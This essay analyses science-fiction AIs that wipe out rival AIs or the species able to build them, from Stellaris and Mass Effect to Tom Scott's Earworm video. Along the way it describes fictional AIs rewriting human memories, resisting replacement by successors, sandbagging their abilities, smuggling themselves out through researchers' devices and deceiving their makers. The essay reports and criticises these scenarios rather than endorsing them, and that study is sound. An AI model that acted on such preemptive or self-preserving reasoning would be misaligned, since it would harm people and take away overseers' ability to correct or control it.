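# Stories of AI that destroys its rivals first, and what they say about the risk of misaligned superintelligence

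## What these stories are and the argument they share

In some science fiction, an artificial intelligence destroys other AIs, or the species that could build them, before they grow strong enough to threaten it. A clear example is in *Stellaris*, a 2016 strategy game in which each player runs an interstellar civilisation. An ancient machine called the Contingency lies dormant while the galaxy's inhabitants develop, and late in the game it may wake and start killing them. The games site TheGamer says its purpose is to prevent a technological singularity (runaway progress, usually driven by AIs that build better AIs) by eliminating "any species capable of creating sentient AI". Paradox Interactive's *Stellaris Dev Diary #72* (2017), the developers' own account, describes a broader aim, which is to end all higher biological life and control or destroy every other synthetic mind. The machine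 is more likely to wake when the galaxy holds more synthetic life.

This plot differs from the robot uprising, which is older and better known. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" to science fiction, artificial servants revolt against the people they work for and kill most of humanity. The Contingency has no such masters. It attacks its victims because of what they might make, and most of them don't know it exists.

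Human characters reasoned this way first. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein refuses to build a mate for his creature because the pair's descendants might endanger mankind. The citizens of Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) ban machinery because they fear what it could eventually become. In the later stories, a machine has the same fear of future artificial beings and acts early against anyone who might build them.

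### The builder argument

The machine's reasoning has five steps. It can fairly be called "the builder argument", since the claim is that even a weak species is dangerous because of the AI it could build.

1. This species can build AI.
2. Some AI it builds could match or exceed me.
3. That AI's goals would conflict with mine.
4. I could not cheaply detect or stop it later.
5. So I should destroy the builders now.

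The list includes neither the species' own weapons nor anything it has done. Steps 1 and 2 are about what the species could make, step 3 is about what that creation would want, and step 4 is about the consequences of waiting. Any of these steps could be wrong. Step 5 depends on all four and also assumes that the attack would work and that killing the builders is better than alternatives such as wrecking their computers, bargaining with them or watching them.

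Even the Contingency fits imperfectly. According to the fan wiki TV Tropes, its makers feared that an advanced civilisation would set off a cataclysm that destroys the universe, not that it would build a competitor to their machine. Step 3 would then read "what they build would destroy everything", which is a worse danger and gives almost anyone a motive to prevent it.

Four terms from research on AI risk make the steps more exact. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A system that outdid the best chemists, generals, lawyers and programmers at their own work would qualify, but a program that can only play chess would not, even if it beat every grandmaster. Step 2 is frightening mainly because a people with no starships could still build a superintelligence, which the machine would then have to deal with.

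A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not endorse. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), for example, robots are ordered to serve people and guard them from harm, and they do this by manipulating people into giving up every pursuit that might lead to an injury. Misalignment is a relation between an AI and its makers, but step 3 of the builder argument is about whether a new AI would clash with the machine that is already there, and the two are easy to confuse. An AI that did exactly what its human makers wanted could be a serious rival to a machine with different goals. And a machine that carries out its makers' order to exterminate other species is, in this sense, aligned.

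The usual reason to expect a clash is that agents with very different final goals still want many of the same things along the way. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps with almost any final goal, such as survival, resources or the absence of competitors. Someone who hopes to found a hospital and someone who hopes to sail round the world both need money first. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Both could be satisfied if everything were a red cube, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, the two are probably at odds over energy. This conflict depends on how much each person wants. Someone content with one red barn has much less reason to fight the cube enthusiast, and people disagree about how far real AI systems would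 resemble the person who wants everything red or the person content with a barn.

A singleton is an agent with no serious competitor and the power to prevent any from arising. A world government would be one if it had the only army on Earth and could detect anyone raising another. A machine that acts on the builder argument is trying to become or remain a singleton.

### Three targets

The argument as written is about a species that might build AI. With small changes, it can also apply to a rival AI that already exists or to the machine's own successor. These cases differ enough that a conclusion about one may not hold for the others.

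A species that might build AI can be centuries away from its first computer, and it may be unable to hit back or even understand what is attacking it. This makes the strike easy but hard to justify, because so much has to happen before the species poses any danger, and the machine could reassess the threat at each stage.

With a rival AI, the first two steps are no longer guesses, because the rival exists and the machine can try to measure it. But the rival can make the same argument about the machine, and each has reason to wonder whether the other has already done so. The most important factor here is the first-strike advantage, which is how much more likely a party is to win if it attacks first. If the advantage is large, both machines have a reason to attack soon even when neither wants a war. Humans may have little role in this version, except as bystanders or as the owners of the hardware.

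A successor is a more familiar kind of rival. Companies routinely replace one AI model with a newer one, and an old model with goals of its own might prefer not to be replaced. The new model can end the old one's pursuit of those goals just by taking over its work, without attacking anybody. The old model would probably respond with something more like sabotage or persuasion than war. In a stranger case, the AI would build the successor itself. It would then face the same difficulty its own makers faced, which is whether the new system will want what its designer wants. If it expects that the new system will not, step 5 becomes just "so I should not build it". If it can pass its goals on reliably, it may welcome the successor.

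These differences affect what researchers can test. Today's AI models have competitors and get replaced, so researchers can put a model in a situation with a rival or a successor and see what it does. They can't run the corresponding experiment with an ancient machine and a young civilisation.

### Preemption and prevention

Strategists distinguish preemptive from preventive strikes more strictly than everyday usage does. A preemptive strike is meant to forestall an attack that the attacker believes is imminent. A preventive strike hits a party that is not about to attack but may become dangerous later. The preventive attacker usually expects the balance of power to shift against it and would rather fight while the odds are good. *Striking First* (2006), a study by the American research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, takes its standard examples of both from Israel. It classes the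 1967 attack on Egypt that began the Six-Day War as preemptive and the 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility as preventive.

By these definitions, a machine that wipes out a species for its potential to build AI is acting preventively, because no hostile AI is about to attack and often none exists. Yet most of the stories present the strike as preemption, a blow that lands just before the enemy's. Governments also blur the distinction. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" for strikes on threats that were not yet imminent, and RAND points out that generations of scholars had used the word more narrowly. International law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defence but usually does not accept preventive ones, so a machine that calls its preventive campaign preemptive is claiming a justification that does not apply to it.

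The strategist Colin Gray's *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines* (2007) distinguishes preemption from preventive war more sharply. In preemption, the enemy has already decided on war and the defender has little choice left, whereas preventive war is discretionary. Gray adds a third category, precautionary war, in which the attacker has no strong conviction that a threat is brewing and only suspects that one might emerge some day. This term fits an attack on a species with no AI better than the usual two. Gray thinks preventive war is common in history and "legal enough", but he denies that it can be a doctrine. He allows it only occasionally, where other instruments would probably fail, the danger is too great to tolerate, the expected benefits far exceed the costs and success is very likely. The Contingency, as TheGamer describes it, instead applies a standing rule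 to any species that fits the description, without judging each case.

According to RAND, how attractive an early attack looks depends on how certain the attacker is that the other side will strike if left alone, and how much better off the attacker would be for going first. In the builder argument, steps 1 to 3 have to establish the certainty, and step 4 establishes the advantage. But a species is easiest to destroy when it is primitive, which is also when the machine knows least about what the species will build, or whether it will build anything. By the time the threat is clear, the strike may have become difficult, so the machine may never have good evidence and an easy war at the same time.

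The decision to strike first also depends on more than the military balance. Israel decided against a preemptive attack on Egypt in October 1973 because the political damage would have outweighed even a considerable military advantage. A machine alone in its galaxy has no allies to lose, but one that suspects it has powerful neighbours might have to consider what they would conclude from watching it exterminate a rival.

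### Hatred and obstacles

Readers tend to remember the machines that hate. In Harlan Ellison's *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* (1967), a computer called AM, formed from the linked military computers of rival powers, kills almost all of humanity and keeps five people alive to torture them. The builder argument doesn't explain why AM keeps them. They are no threat, and a machine concerned only with future competitors would have killed them with the rest, or made sure they could build nothing and then ignored them.

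A machine can destroy a species that is in its way without hating it. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared humans to ants on land that an engineer plans to flood for a hydroelectric scheme, though the engineer doesn't hate ants. If the species permanently lost the ability to build AI, a machine that hated it would keep attacking, while one that only wanted to prevent rivals would have no reason to continue unless it also wanted the land.

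That last condition matters because the anthill illustrates a different danger from the builder argument. The ants die as a side effect, regardless of what they can do. An indifferent AI might likewise kill people by using up what they need to live, without considering them as builders. The builder argument adds a separate motive, which would apply even to a machine that had no use for anything humans own. The two motives can operate together, and the people harmed might struggle to tell which was at work.

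Fiction often mixes them with malice. TV Tropes describes the Contingency as driven insane by its long entombment and barely able to hide its glee in the killing, so the clear case from the opening is less dispassionate than its purpose suggests. The obvious dramatic reason is that a gloating villain is easier to write, and to play against, than a process that acts on a calculation.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

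No superintelligence exists, so all the evidence about how one would treat its rivals is indirect, some of it much more so than the rest.

A story can let a reader follow every step of a machine's reasoning from its premises to a massacre, but it can't show that the reasoning is right or likely to occur, because the author decides what the machine knows, whether its fears are sound and whether the attack works. Counting the stories in which the machine strikes first doesn't help either, since writers and publishers select for plot, which creates a distortion the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "good story bias". Scenario fiction, written to show how a real forecast or argument could play out, is somewhat better because it sets out particular steps that other people can check. Any errors in the forecast or argument still carry over into the story.

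Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can determine whether striking first would be the best move given certain goals, odds and costs. It doesn't tell us whether a real AI would have those goals or face those odds. Proposals for governments or companies to stop rival AI projects provide evidence about people. They show that serious people find parts of the argument persuasive when they hold the advantage themselves.

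Tests of existing AI models come closest to direct observation. A researcher can tell a model that it will be replaced, give it a way to interfere and record what it does. The result applies only to that model in that situation, and different wording may change it. The model may also behave differently because the scenario resembles a test, or reproduce a plot that is common in its training text. Incidents outside the laboratory are less artificial, but there are few of them, and investigators often have to reconstruct the causes afterwards. Applying either kind of evidence to a superintelligence means extrapolating from present-day models.

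Studies of audiences, and of what language models absorb from their training text, examine the stories' influence, which is separate from their accuracy. A story could be a very poor forecast and still be worth worrying about if a model trained on enough copies of it learned how a machine in that position is supposed to behave.

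## Machines that wipe out species able to build AI

Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers, among the best-known exterminating machines in science fiction, kill because their long-dead makers ordered them to, not because their victims might build AI. Later writers kept the ancient machines and the emptied galaxy but gave the machines a motive of their own. In some versions, they fear what young species will build.

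### The Berserkers and their descendants

*Without a Thought* (Saberhagen, 1963), which the magazine *If* ran that January as "Fortress Ship", described the first of these machines, the berserker. A berserker is an automated warship with a cross-section nearly the size of New Jersey, left over from a war between forgotten interstellar empires. It can turn the surface of a colonised planet into dust and steam in two days. People in the story believe that decaying atoms in a block deep inside it determine its tactics, which would make it impossible to predict, but its basic command is always to destroy every living thing.

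The machine shows little concern about AI in the plot. It has a beam that stops both human and electronic brains from planning. To test whether the beam is working on Del Murray, a pilot and sometime computer specialist, it proposes a simplified game of checkers by radio. Murray can't play while the beam is on, but his animal companion Newton can follow diagrams. Murray prepares a small box for each position on the board and fills it with coloured beads, one colour for each possible move. Newton draws a bead without looking, makes the move and, after a lost game, throws away the beads he used. This removes the bad moves, and within a few hours Newton is playing perfectly from the boxes. The method works in real life too. In 1961 the British researcher Donald Michie used matchboxes full of beads to make a machine that learned noughts and crosses.

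Murray has built a learning machine out of trade goods in the middle of a battle, and a machine trying to prevent future rivals would consider that skill a greater threat than his missiles. The berserker never recognizes the threat. It takes the improving play as a sign that someone aboard still has a working mind, and holds off its attack.

A berserker's orders and the builder argument lead to different targets. A berserker would sterilise a planet with nothing on it but moss, while a machine that feared rivals could leave that planet alone for a billion years. If a planet had a civilisation of computers and no living things, a berserker would have no standing reason to attack it, but a machine that feared rivals would have to deal with the computers at once.

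The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Berserkers* traces the idea back to Theodore Sturgeon's "There Is No Defense" (1948), which has a similar doomsday machine, and covers several decades of later imitators. One of these, Piers Anthony's *Macroscope* (1969), is closer to the builder argument because its weapon is selective. An alien "Destroyer" broadcasts a signal that erases any mind able to understand it, so it harms only species clever enough to be dangerous.

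In Gregory Benford's Galactic Center novels, which began with *In the Ocean of Night* in 1977, organic species built self-replicating AIs and then destroyed themselves, as the novelist Larry Niven explains in his *Reason* review, "Horror Stories for Bright People". The surviving machines, called "mechs", have come to see biological civilisations as unstable and dangerous, and their makers' fate is at least some evidence for that view. They destroy such civilisations wherever they find them.

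In the later books, though, the mechs' serious competitors are other mechs, and fear of future AI is hard to find. Tolley (2020), in *Distinguishing Between Biological and Machine Civilization Techno-signatures*, compares Benford's humans to mice in a house whose owners want them gone. Niven reports that in *Great Sky River* (1987) the mech cities put a low priority on hunting humans and spend some of their effort raiding one another. Machines and organic beings also form alliances and switch sides.

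Alastair Reynolds's Inhibitors, from the series that opens with *Revelation Space* (2000), are semi-sentient machines planted across the galaxy to suppress civilisations as soon as they begin to travel between stars. According to the review site SciFi Mind, they originated in the Dawn War, a conflict billions of years ago that convinced one ancient civilisation that intelligent life would survive only if something held it back. In *Redemption Ark* (2002), the Inhibitors also want to manage the Milky Way's collision with the Andromeda galaxy, due in about three billion years, without star-faring species getting in the way. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that such a plan "may even be ultimately benevolent". The victims don't know about the plan, and Publishers Weekly's review of *Redemption Ark* describes the Inhibitors simply as a swarm that exists to destroy all biological intelligence.

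The Inhibitors' reasoning is similar to the builder argument, but about starships instead of AI. A young species can build starships, star-faring species fight, and nobody can contain a war once it has spread across the galaxy. By this reasoning, the Inhibitors would destroy a star-faring species that had given up computers, but could ignore one that filled its planet with AI and never left.

### The Contingency

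In June 2017, Paradox Interactive explained why the Contingency, the sleeping machine of *Stellaris*, had replaced a more ordinary robot uprising. In the earlier version, synthetic servants rebelled inside the empires. The developers disliked how this played because the game had no good way to represent the rebels' infiltration and subversion, so each empire suffered a string of frustrating events on its own. Players called it "Spaceport Destruction Simulator". An invading fleet was easier to understand, and empires could band together to fight it.

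The developers also objected to the story, because they couldn't see why a few rebels from a few ordinary empires would threaten a whole galaxy, or where the rebels would get the warships. If sapient machines were that powerful, empires whose citizens had turned themselves into machines should have been just as formidable, but they weren't.

An AI that revolts starts with whatever it can seize. But an ancient machine has had ages to prepare, which may be why so many of these plots place the strongest AI in the distant past. The first superintelligence on Earth would have no such head start, so anyone who predicts that it would win has to explain how it gets from a rented data centre to overwhelming force.

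The developers gave no reason within the story why more synthetic life makes the Contingency more likely to wake. But the rule fits a machine that is trying to stop species from creating sentient AI, since a large synthetic population is the clearest evidence that they have done so. The rule also keeps part of the old uprising, because players who fill their empires with robots still increase the danger.

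The Contingency fits the builder argument oddly because it strikes late, when synthetics are common and its targets already have fleets. It partly makes up for the delay by broadcasting a signal that can take control of synthetics and make them help with the killing, so the more of them there are, the more weapons it has. A machine that could not hack its rivals would gain little from their greater numbers.

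One player complained below the announcement that science-minded empires, which rely on robots, would now be unplayable. The complaint shows how a known threat can deter people, since players who know the rule can decide to build fewer robots. The galaxy's inhabitants don't know the rule, so it can't influence them. If the Contingency only wanted fewer AIs in the galaxy, it could have tried a public warning first.

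### The Reapers

In *Mass Effect 3* (2012), the last game of a BioWare trilogy, enormous sentient ships called Reapers return every 50,000 years to harvest every species with advanced technology, leaving the younger ones to develop. At the end, the Catalyst, the intelligence that directs them, explains why, telling the hero, Commander Shepard, "The created will always rebel against their creators." It argues that organic species build synthetic ones, which turn on them and would eventually exterminate all organic life without intervention. The Reapers therefore harvest the civilisations that are near this point and preserve what they were inside new Reapers.

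A later add-on, *Leviathan*, gives the Catalyst's history. A species called the Leviathans ruled over other species, which kept building machines that destroyed them. The Leviathans created the Catalyst to solve this problem, but it decided that they were part of the problem and harvested them first. This history is some of the better evidence for the Catalyst's claim that created beings rebel against their creators.

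The Reapers kill organic beings in order to save organic life, which is consistent only if their goal is for some organic life to exist at all times, whichever species that is. The harvest could then be justified, provided that synthetics would otherwise kill everything, down to primitive species on distant planets, and that nothing gentler would prevent it. The second condition looks doubtful. The Reapers can defeat every fleet in the galaxy, so they could presumably destroy each hostile AI as it appeared and leave its builders alive. The builders might make more, in which case the Reapers would have to keep policing them indefinitely, as they already do with the harvests.

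The trilogy also includes a case that tests the word "always". A people called the quarians built the geth, networked machines, as labourers. When the geth began to ask whether they had souls, the quarians attacked first, trying to shut them down. The quarians lost the war and fled their home world, and the geth let the survivors go. In the third game, a player who has made the right choices can arrange peace between them, and the geth start helping the quarians to resettle.

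A single lasting peace would refute the Catalyst's claim as worded. The Catalyst could weaken the claim to "sooner or later", because it has watched many cycles and the peace between the geth and the quarians is very new when Shepard arrives. No peace, however long, could refute that version. The harvests also end each generation of civilisations before anyone can see how its arrangements would have turned out. The Reapers have tampered with the evidence too. In the first game, one of them recruits a faction of geth to attack organic species. Players who make other choices see the geth or the quarians wiped out, so the story supports the Catalyst in some playthroughs and contradicts it in others.

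The original ending let Shepard destroy the Reapers along with all other synthetic life, take control of them, or merge organic and synthetic life throughout the galaxy. Players reacted furiously, and one complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. The critic Katherine Cross, in Uncanny Magazine's *Trash Fantasias, or Why Mass Effect 3's Ending Was Bad Actually*, writes that she first thought the ending flawed but misunderstood, then changed her mind after replaying the trilogy in 2020. Her partner calls the choice "choose-your-colour genocide". Cross objects that destroying the Reapers also exterminates the geth and the hero's own AI crewmate, that controlling them effectively enslaves them, and that merging organic and synthetic life changes the bodies of billions who might have refused.

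Kenneth Shepard, a critic at the games site Fanbyte, had defended the ending because it denied players a solution without sacrifice. Cross answers that for more than a hundred hours the series had rewarded players for finding such solutions, and that the ending lets one person decide the fate of whole species without anything in the text challenging the choice. She objects mainly to the storytelling, but her criticism also shows how little room the game leaves for doubting the Catalyst. None of the three original options lets the player reject the Catalyst's premise. BioWare's free *Extended Cut*, released that summer, added the option to refuse, after which the Reapers complete the harvest. A player who refuses because they think the Catalyst is wrong loses the war, but that defeat is no evidence about whether created beings always rebel.

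### The Eschaton and Prime Intellect

In Charles Stross's novel *Singularity Sky* (2003), an AI called the Eschaton arises on Earth, scatters most of humanity among the stars and leaves them a commandment: "Thou shalt not violate causality within my historic light cone." Faster-than-light travel makes it possible to send ships or messages into the past, and someone could use this to prevent the Eschaton from ever existing. The ban covers the region of space and time from which such interference could reach the Eschaton, and civilisations that break the ban risk destruction.

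The risk of being erased from history gives the Eschaton a stronger reason to act early than any rival AI could, because a machine that has fallen behind a competitor can still bargain, hide or fight. Nobody has to hate the Eschaton for this to happen, since a careless experiment would be enough.

The Eschaton is also more restrained than the other machines. It publicly forbids one kind of act and otherwise largely leaves humans alone. When a backward empire sends its fleet through time to reach an invaded colony before the date the fleet set out, the Eschaton has an engineer aboard to sabotage the attempt. If the sabotage succeeds, nobody has to destroy the empire. The Contingency has no comparable measure between lying dormant and mass killing.

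In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, which he put online in 2002, a programmer named Lawrence builds a computer, Prime Intellect, around Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Prime Intellect learns to control matter directly, abolishes death and remakes the universe for the people in its care. It exterminates alien life because aliens might one day endanger those people, and the laws protect only humans.

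The rule compares the expected harm from a species (the chance that it will ever harm a human, multiplied by the size of the harm) with the harm of removing it, which is zero because alien lives don't count. The rule therefore favors removal whenever that chance is above zero, and nobody can prove that it is exactly zero. The machine would remove a species without any evidence that it is hostile or even has technology. Giving alien lives some weight would protect the harmless species, but whoever wrote the rule would have had to think of aliens. Prime Intellect is therefore misaligned, even though it obeys its instructions exactly.

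The table compares the seven machines with the steps of the builder argument.

| Machine | Can the targets build AI? | Could it match the machine? | Why would there be a clash? | Why not wait? | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berserkers | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | No reason given | Standing orders | Kill all life |
| Benford's machines | They once did | Not the main worry | Organic species are unstable | They remain dangerous | Destroy organic civilisations |
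| Inhibitors | Starships matter instead | Irrelevant | Star-faring species fight | The wars would spread | Destroy species that reach the stars |
| The Contingency | Yes | Yes, through a singularity | The result could be a cataclysm | Nobody might survive it | Wakes and sterilises the galaxy |
| The Reapers | Yes | It could destroy all organic life | The created always rebel | Organic life would end | Harvest every 50,000 years |
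| The Eschaton | Time travel matters instead | It could erase the machine | An accident is enough | No chance to respond | Punishes offenders |
| Prime Intellect | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Any chance of harm to humans | The law forbids inaction | Removes all aliens |

Only the Contingency and the Reapers make AI their central concern, and both claim to be protecting something larger than themselves. The Eschaton openly defends its own existence, but against time machines. The pure form of the argument, in which a machine kills a species solely to spare itself a future competitor, is rarer than the genre's reputation suggests and appears in none of these seven cases.

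### The same logic as an explanation for the silent sky

Scientists have used similar reasoning to explain why nobody has found a trace of a spacefaring civilisation, even though the galaxy is old enough for one to have crossed it many times. This puzzle is known as the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was.

The berserker hypothesis is that we see no alien civilisations because machines wiped them out. The machines would be von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local materials and send them to other stars. In *Fermi's Paradox*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2009) describes two ways such probes could become killers. Malevolent makers could design them to kill, in which case the makers must have been among the first technological civilisations in the galaxy. Or a copying error could turn a harmless probe into a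 weapon and be passed on to its descendants.

One strength of the hypothesis is that killer probes would need to be launched only once. Many other explanations of the silence require every civilisation to behave alike, for example by destroying itself, and would fail if there were a single exception. The astronomer and novelist David Brin concluded in 1983 that the killer-probe hypothesis was one of only two that fitted the observations without assuming such uniformity. Ćirković, who reports Brin's conclusion, sees an advantage in a natural mechanism of the same kind, such as gamma-ray bursts that set back life across much of the galaxy at once, because scientists understand how such a mechanism could work.

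The accidental version faces a further difficulty. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) examines mutant probes that stop recognising their relatives and consume them as raw material. The equations in the title describe predators and prey. In the textbook form, with x prey and y predators,

dx/dt = ax − bxy and dy/dt = cxy − dy.

The prey multiply at rate a and die when predators catch them, and the predators starve at rate d unless they feed. Neither population disappears, because predators that eat most of the prey soon run short of food. Instead, the two populations cycle around a balance at x = d/c and y = a/b. The paper finds that predator probes can't thin out the other probes enough to explain their absence. This counts against explanations that rely on mutant probes feeding on their victims, but a Berserker could refuel from asteroids and starlight,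 so it wouldn't starve after killing its last victim.

The dark forest hypothesis takes its name from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), in which a character derives it from two axioms: survival is every civilisation's first need, and civilisations keep expanding while the amount of matter stays the same. The argument also assumes that nobody can be sure of a stranger's intentions across interstellar distances, and that a backward species may overtake its neighbours in a "technological explosion". The prudent course is therefore to hide and to destroy anyone who becomes visible. Unlike the nearly empty galaxy that berserkers would leave, a dark forest could be full of civilisations keeping quiet.

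The technological explosion has the same role as AI in the builder argument. Whether mutual suspicion makes shooting the best move is a question for game theory.

*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) argues that civilisations moving very close to the speed of light would have strong motives to hide or to destroy potential enemies in advance, because they age slowly compared with the galaxy around them. In one of the paper's examples, a year in the galaxy takes less than an hour aboard the vessel. At that rate, two centuries of another civilisation's industrial history would pass in about eight days for the travellers. The argument applies only to civilisations that choose to live at such speeds, and nobody knows whether any do.

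In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Wim Naudé argues that any advanced civilisation we meet is likely to be an AI. He assumes that Earth is typical, so if our technology leads to superintelligence, other civilisations' technology probably does too, and some of them may be hundreds of millions of years ahead of us. His two reasons to fear such an AI are the dark forest and a race to colonise the galaxy, in which it would want to claim Earth's neighbourhood before humans could expand. It might not need to send a ship, because it could broadcast a computer program that takes over any civilisation that runs it.

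Naudé illustrates the first reason with a simple game in which an alien civilisation that detects Earth can strike or do nothing. The game assumes that striking brings the alien a gain and no loss, so striking is always the better choice. Naudé concedes that a strike could reveal the attacker's position, but the game's payoffs don't include this risk. He also concedes that humans may be projecting their own habits onto machines. Superintelligent AIs might prefer to cooperate or to avoid one another, and a civilisation that could make anything it wanted from local materials would have less reason to conquer. These doubts appear near the end of his paper, but they weaken both of his reasons, which depend on alien AIs competing much as humans do.

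Naudé mainly recommends speeding up AI development so that humanity has some defence. If the aliens are a hundred million years ahead, gaining fifty years closes 0.00005 per cent of the gap. And if they are watching for species that might build AI, building it faster is what would most likely provoke them. Naudé also repeats other researchers' advice to maintain radio silence and avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilisation. That advice is consistent with speeding up AI only if aliens would notice radio signals or expansion but miss the AI.

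Earth's survival counts against all of these scenarios, especially those in which machines kill all life. Oxygen has made Earth's atmosphere unusual for more than two billion years. Naudé cites an estimate that self-replicating probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in 500,000 years, so two billion years would have been enough for about 4,000 crossings. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2013 that even slowly multiplying killer probes would very probably have found and destroyed us by now.

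One reply is Ćirković's suggestion that the probes could home in on artificial radio transmissions, which would reveal a young civilisation. Earth has been transmitting strongly for only about a century. Our signals would take nine years to reach a probe nine light years away, and the probe would need another 90 years to get here at a tenth of the speed of light. Only probes within about that distance would have had time to arrive, so our survival is little evidence about any farther away. Ćirković also suggests that faulty probes could have left pockets of the galaxy untouched, and we may live in one.

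A third reply, drawn from the stories, is that humans haven't crossed the threshold yet. We don't travel between stars, so the Inhibitors would have no reason to act, and the Reapers would have passed over our ancestors at the last harvest as too primitive. This reply also fits the builder argument best, since a machine guarding against future AI could tolerate bacteria and dinosaurs as long as it could watch them.

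All three replies make the hypothesis harder to test, because a probe waiting for a louder signal or a later stage of technology would look the same from Earth as no probe. A dead probe in the asteroid belt or the ruins of a bombarded civilisation on another planet would be evidence for the hypothesis, but nobody has found either.

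## First machines on Earth that suppress later ones

In stories set on Earth, the first powerful AI may be only days ahead of the next one, while the ancient machines of space opera have had ages to prepare for a rival. The first AI on Earth also usually runs on hardware owned by the people who could build its competitor. Some of these machines stop a second AI from appearing, and others destroy or ally with one that already exists.

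### Earworm

In a six-minute video by the British YouTube presenter Tom Scott, a copyright filter called Earworm becomes superintelligent and prevents anything like it from being created later. The video, *The Artificial Intelligence That Deleted A Century*, came out on 6 December 2018, according to its catalogue entry on TheTVDB (2023). The European Union was then negotiating a copyright law that critics expected to force websites to filter uploads automatically. Scott narrates from an imagined future in which humanity forgot more than a century of pop culture in the last week of December 2028 and never found this strange.

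The most detailed account of the plot is TwinMind's *The Artificial Intelligence That Deleted A Century*, a machine-generated summary. Engineers at a live-streaming company called Watch Now want software that removes copyrighted content with minimal disruption, using a European master database of protected audio, video and text. They build it on an experimental framework for general AI, although a narrow program would be the usual choice. With plenty of money from investors, they also give it far more computing power than it needs. The team has little experience and no safety procedures. They launch the filter on the Friday evening before the Christmas break and leave it unsupervised.

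Earworm takes a day to become smarter than a human, four more hours to become ten times smarter, and another ten minutes to reach superintelligence. The spare hardware matters because more chips could not arrive in time for growth this fast. The Friday before Christmas 2028 is 22 December, so Earworm is superintelligent by late on the 23rd. On the 27th, a factory in Arizona releases the first "mites", self-replicating machines so small that billions would fit in one pixel.

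Those four days are the least convincing part of the plot. Earworm has to design machines nobody has ever made, get a factory to produce them and have them work in the open, with almost no chance to experiment. It makes one mistake, when the first mites kill or injure a few people near the factory and it learns that death is too disruptive. A real superintelligence might do all this by calculation, or might need months of laboratory work, during which people could notice. Nobody knows which, and the video assumes that the work can be done quickly.

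The disaster comes from the words "our system" in the instructions. The engineers meant their own service, but TV Tropes' *YMMV / Tom Scott* explains that Earworm takes the words to mean the entire world, so its job includes even a hard drive in a stranger's house. The page calls the video a new take on the paperclip maximiser, Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them. The mites wipe computers and discs and scramble the ink in books and sheet music. They also have to alter human memory, since anyone who remembers a Beatles song can write it down again. Afterwards people know that the Beatles, J. K. Rowling and George Lucas were famous but can't recall their work.

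By now Earworm is controlling people. It takes passwords and encryption methods from their heads, targets technical experts who might develop a defence, and adjusts the thoughts of anyone distressed. All of this helps with the deletion, so Earworm needs no separate desire for power to do it.

Earworm also steers AI researchers towards other projects. Its instructions don't mention AI, but only another superintelligence could plausibly undo its deletion of every protected work, so preventing one is an instrumental goal. If a university later built a superintelligence and asked it for good music, it might reconstruct the lost songs from whatever traces remain, and if asked for a cure for brain disease, it would find the mites. Even a second copyright filter would be a threat, because it might interpret "our system" to mean one website and treat Earworm as an intruder.

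Earworm has a reason to suppress later rivals only because the deletion has to last. If the engineers had asked it to delete certain files from certain servers by Monday, it could have finished the job, and a rival that appeared afterwards couldn't have made it fail.

Earworm has unusually good evidence for the first two steps of the builder argument, because humans have just made a superintelligence by accident on a streaming company's budget. But the fourth step, that the machine could not easily detect or stop a rival later, is false in its world. Earworm has trillions of mites in human brains and can catch a dangerous idea almost as soon as someone has it, so it would gain very little by killing the builders. Better surveillance weakens a machine's reason to exterminate people, but Earworm's method takes away their control over their own minds.

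According to TV Tropes, Earworm would probably have wiped everyone out if it had not, by luck, been instructed to minimise disruption. According to TwinMind, Earworm also needs living people for their passwords, but that reason would no longer apply once it had opened every encrypted file. The instruction isn't very secure protection either, because extinction would be hugely disruptive for a short time but would prevent any disruption afterwards. A machine that counted disruption over a long enough period might therefore prefer extinction.

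A machine clever enough to rewrite memories would presumably know what the engineers meant, so the plot needs Earworm to understand them and still pursue the literal instruction. Current language models usually interpret phrases like "our system" sensibly, which makes a disaster caused purely by literal-mindedness look less likely than it did in 2018. But a system may still understand what people want and pursue a different goal.

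On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user named Bill recommended the video as a short introduction to misalignment that doesn't try to explain technical terms. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) sorts real and fictional failures by type, and one of its fictional cases is an unnamed video that seems, from its description, to be Earworm. (This Scott is Peter Scott, not the video's presenter.) The paper classes the harm as mental and cultural, and the failure as intentional but not malicious, and very hard to prevent.

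These last two ratings seem generous to the engineers. Scott and Yampolskiy call a failure negligent if people didn't foresee it but could have, and leaving an experimental general AI alone over Christmas appears to qualify. They acknowledge that such ratings are partly subjective. More seriously, their scheme has no category for a failure that stops people from building anything that could correct it, which may be the worst thing about Earworm's world.

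### Destroying the rival

A machine can also destroy its rivals out of concern for people. *Background gods* (Marnoch, 2021) is about an AI whose makers gave it the core values of protection, philanthropy and progress. It wakes in a university supercomputer with no network connection and learns to pick up nearby radio signals through its own circuits. While pretending to be a slightly above-average program, it smuggles itself out in pieces through the researchers' phones and laptops, then convinces them that their project has failed.

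Dozens of similar projects are under way elsewhere, some close to success. A few could compete with the AI, and others could harm humanity. The AI decides that these two dangers are the same, because nobody would protect humanity if the AI were destroyed. It deletes every project it considers a likely threat and absorbs a handful of others with compatible designs or values.

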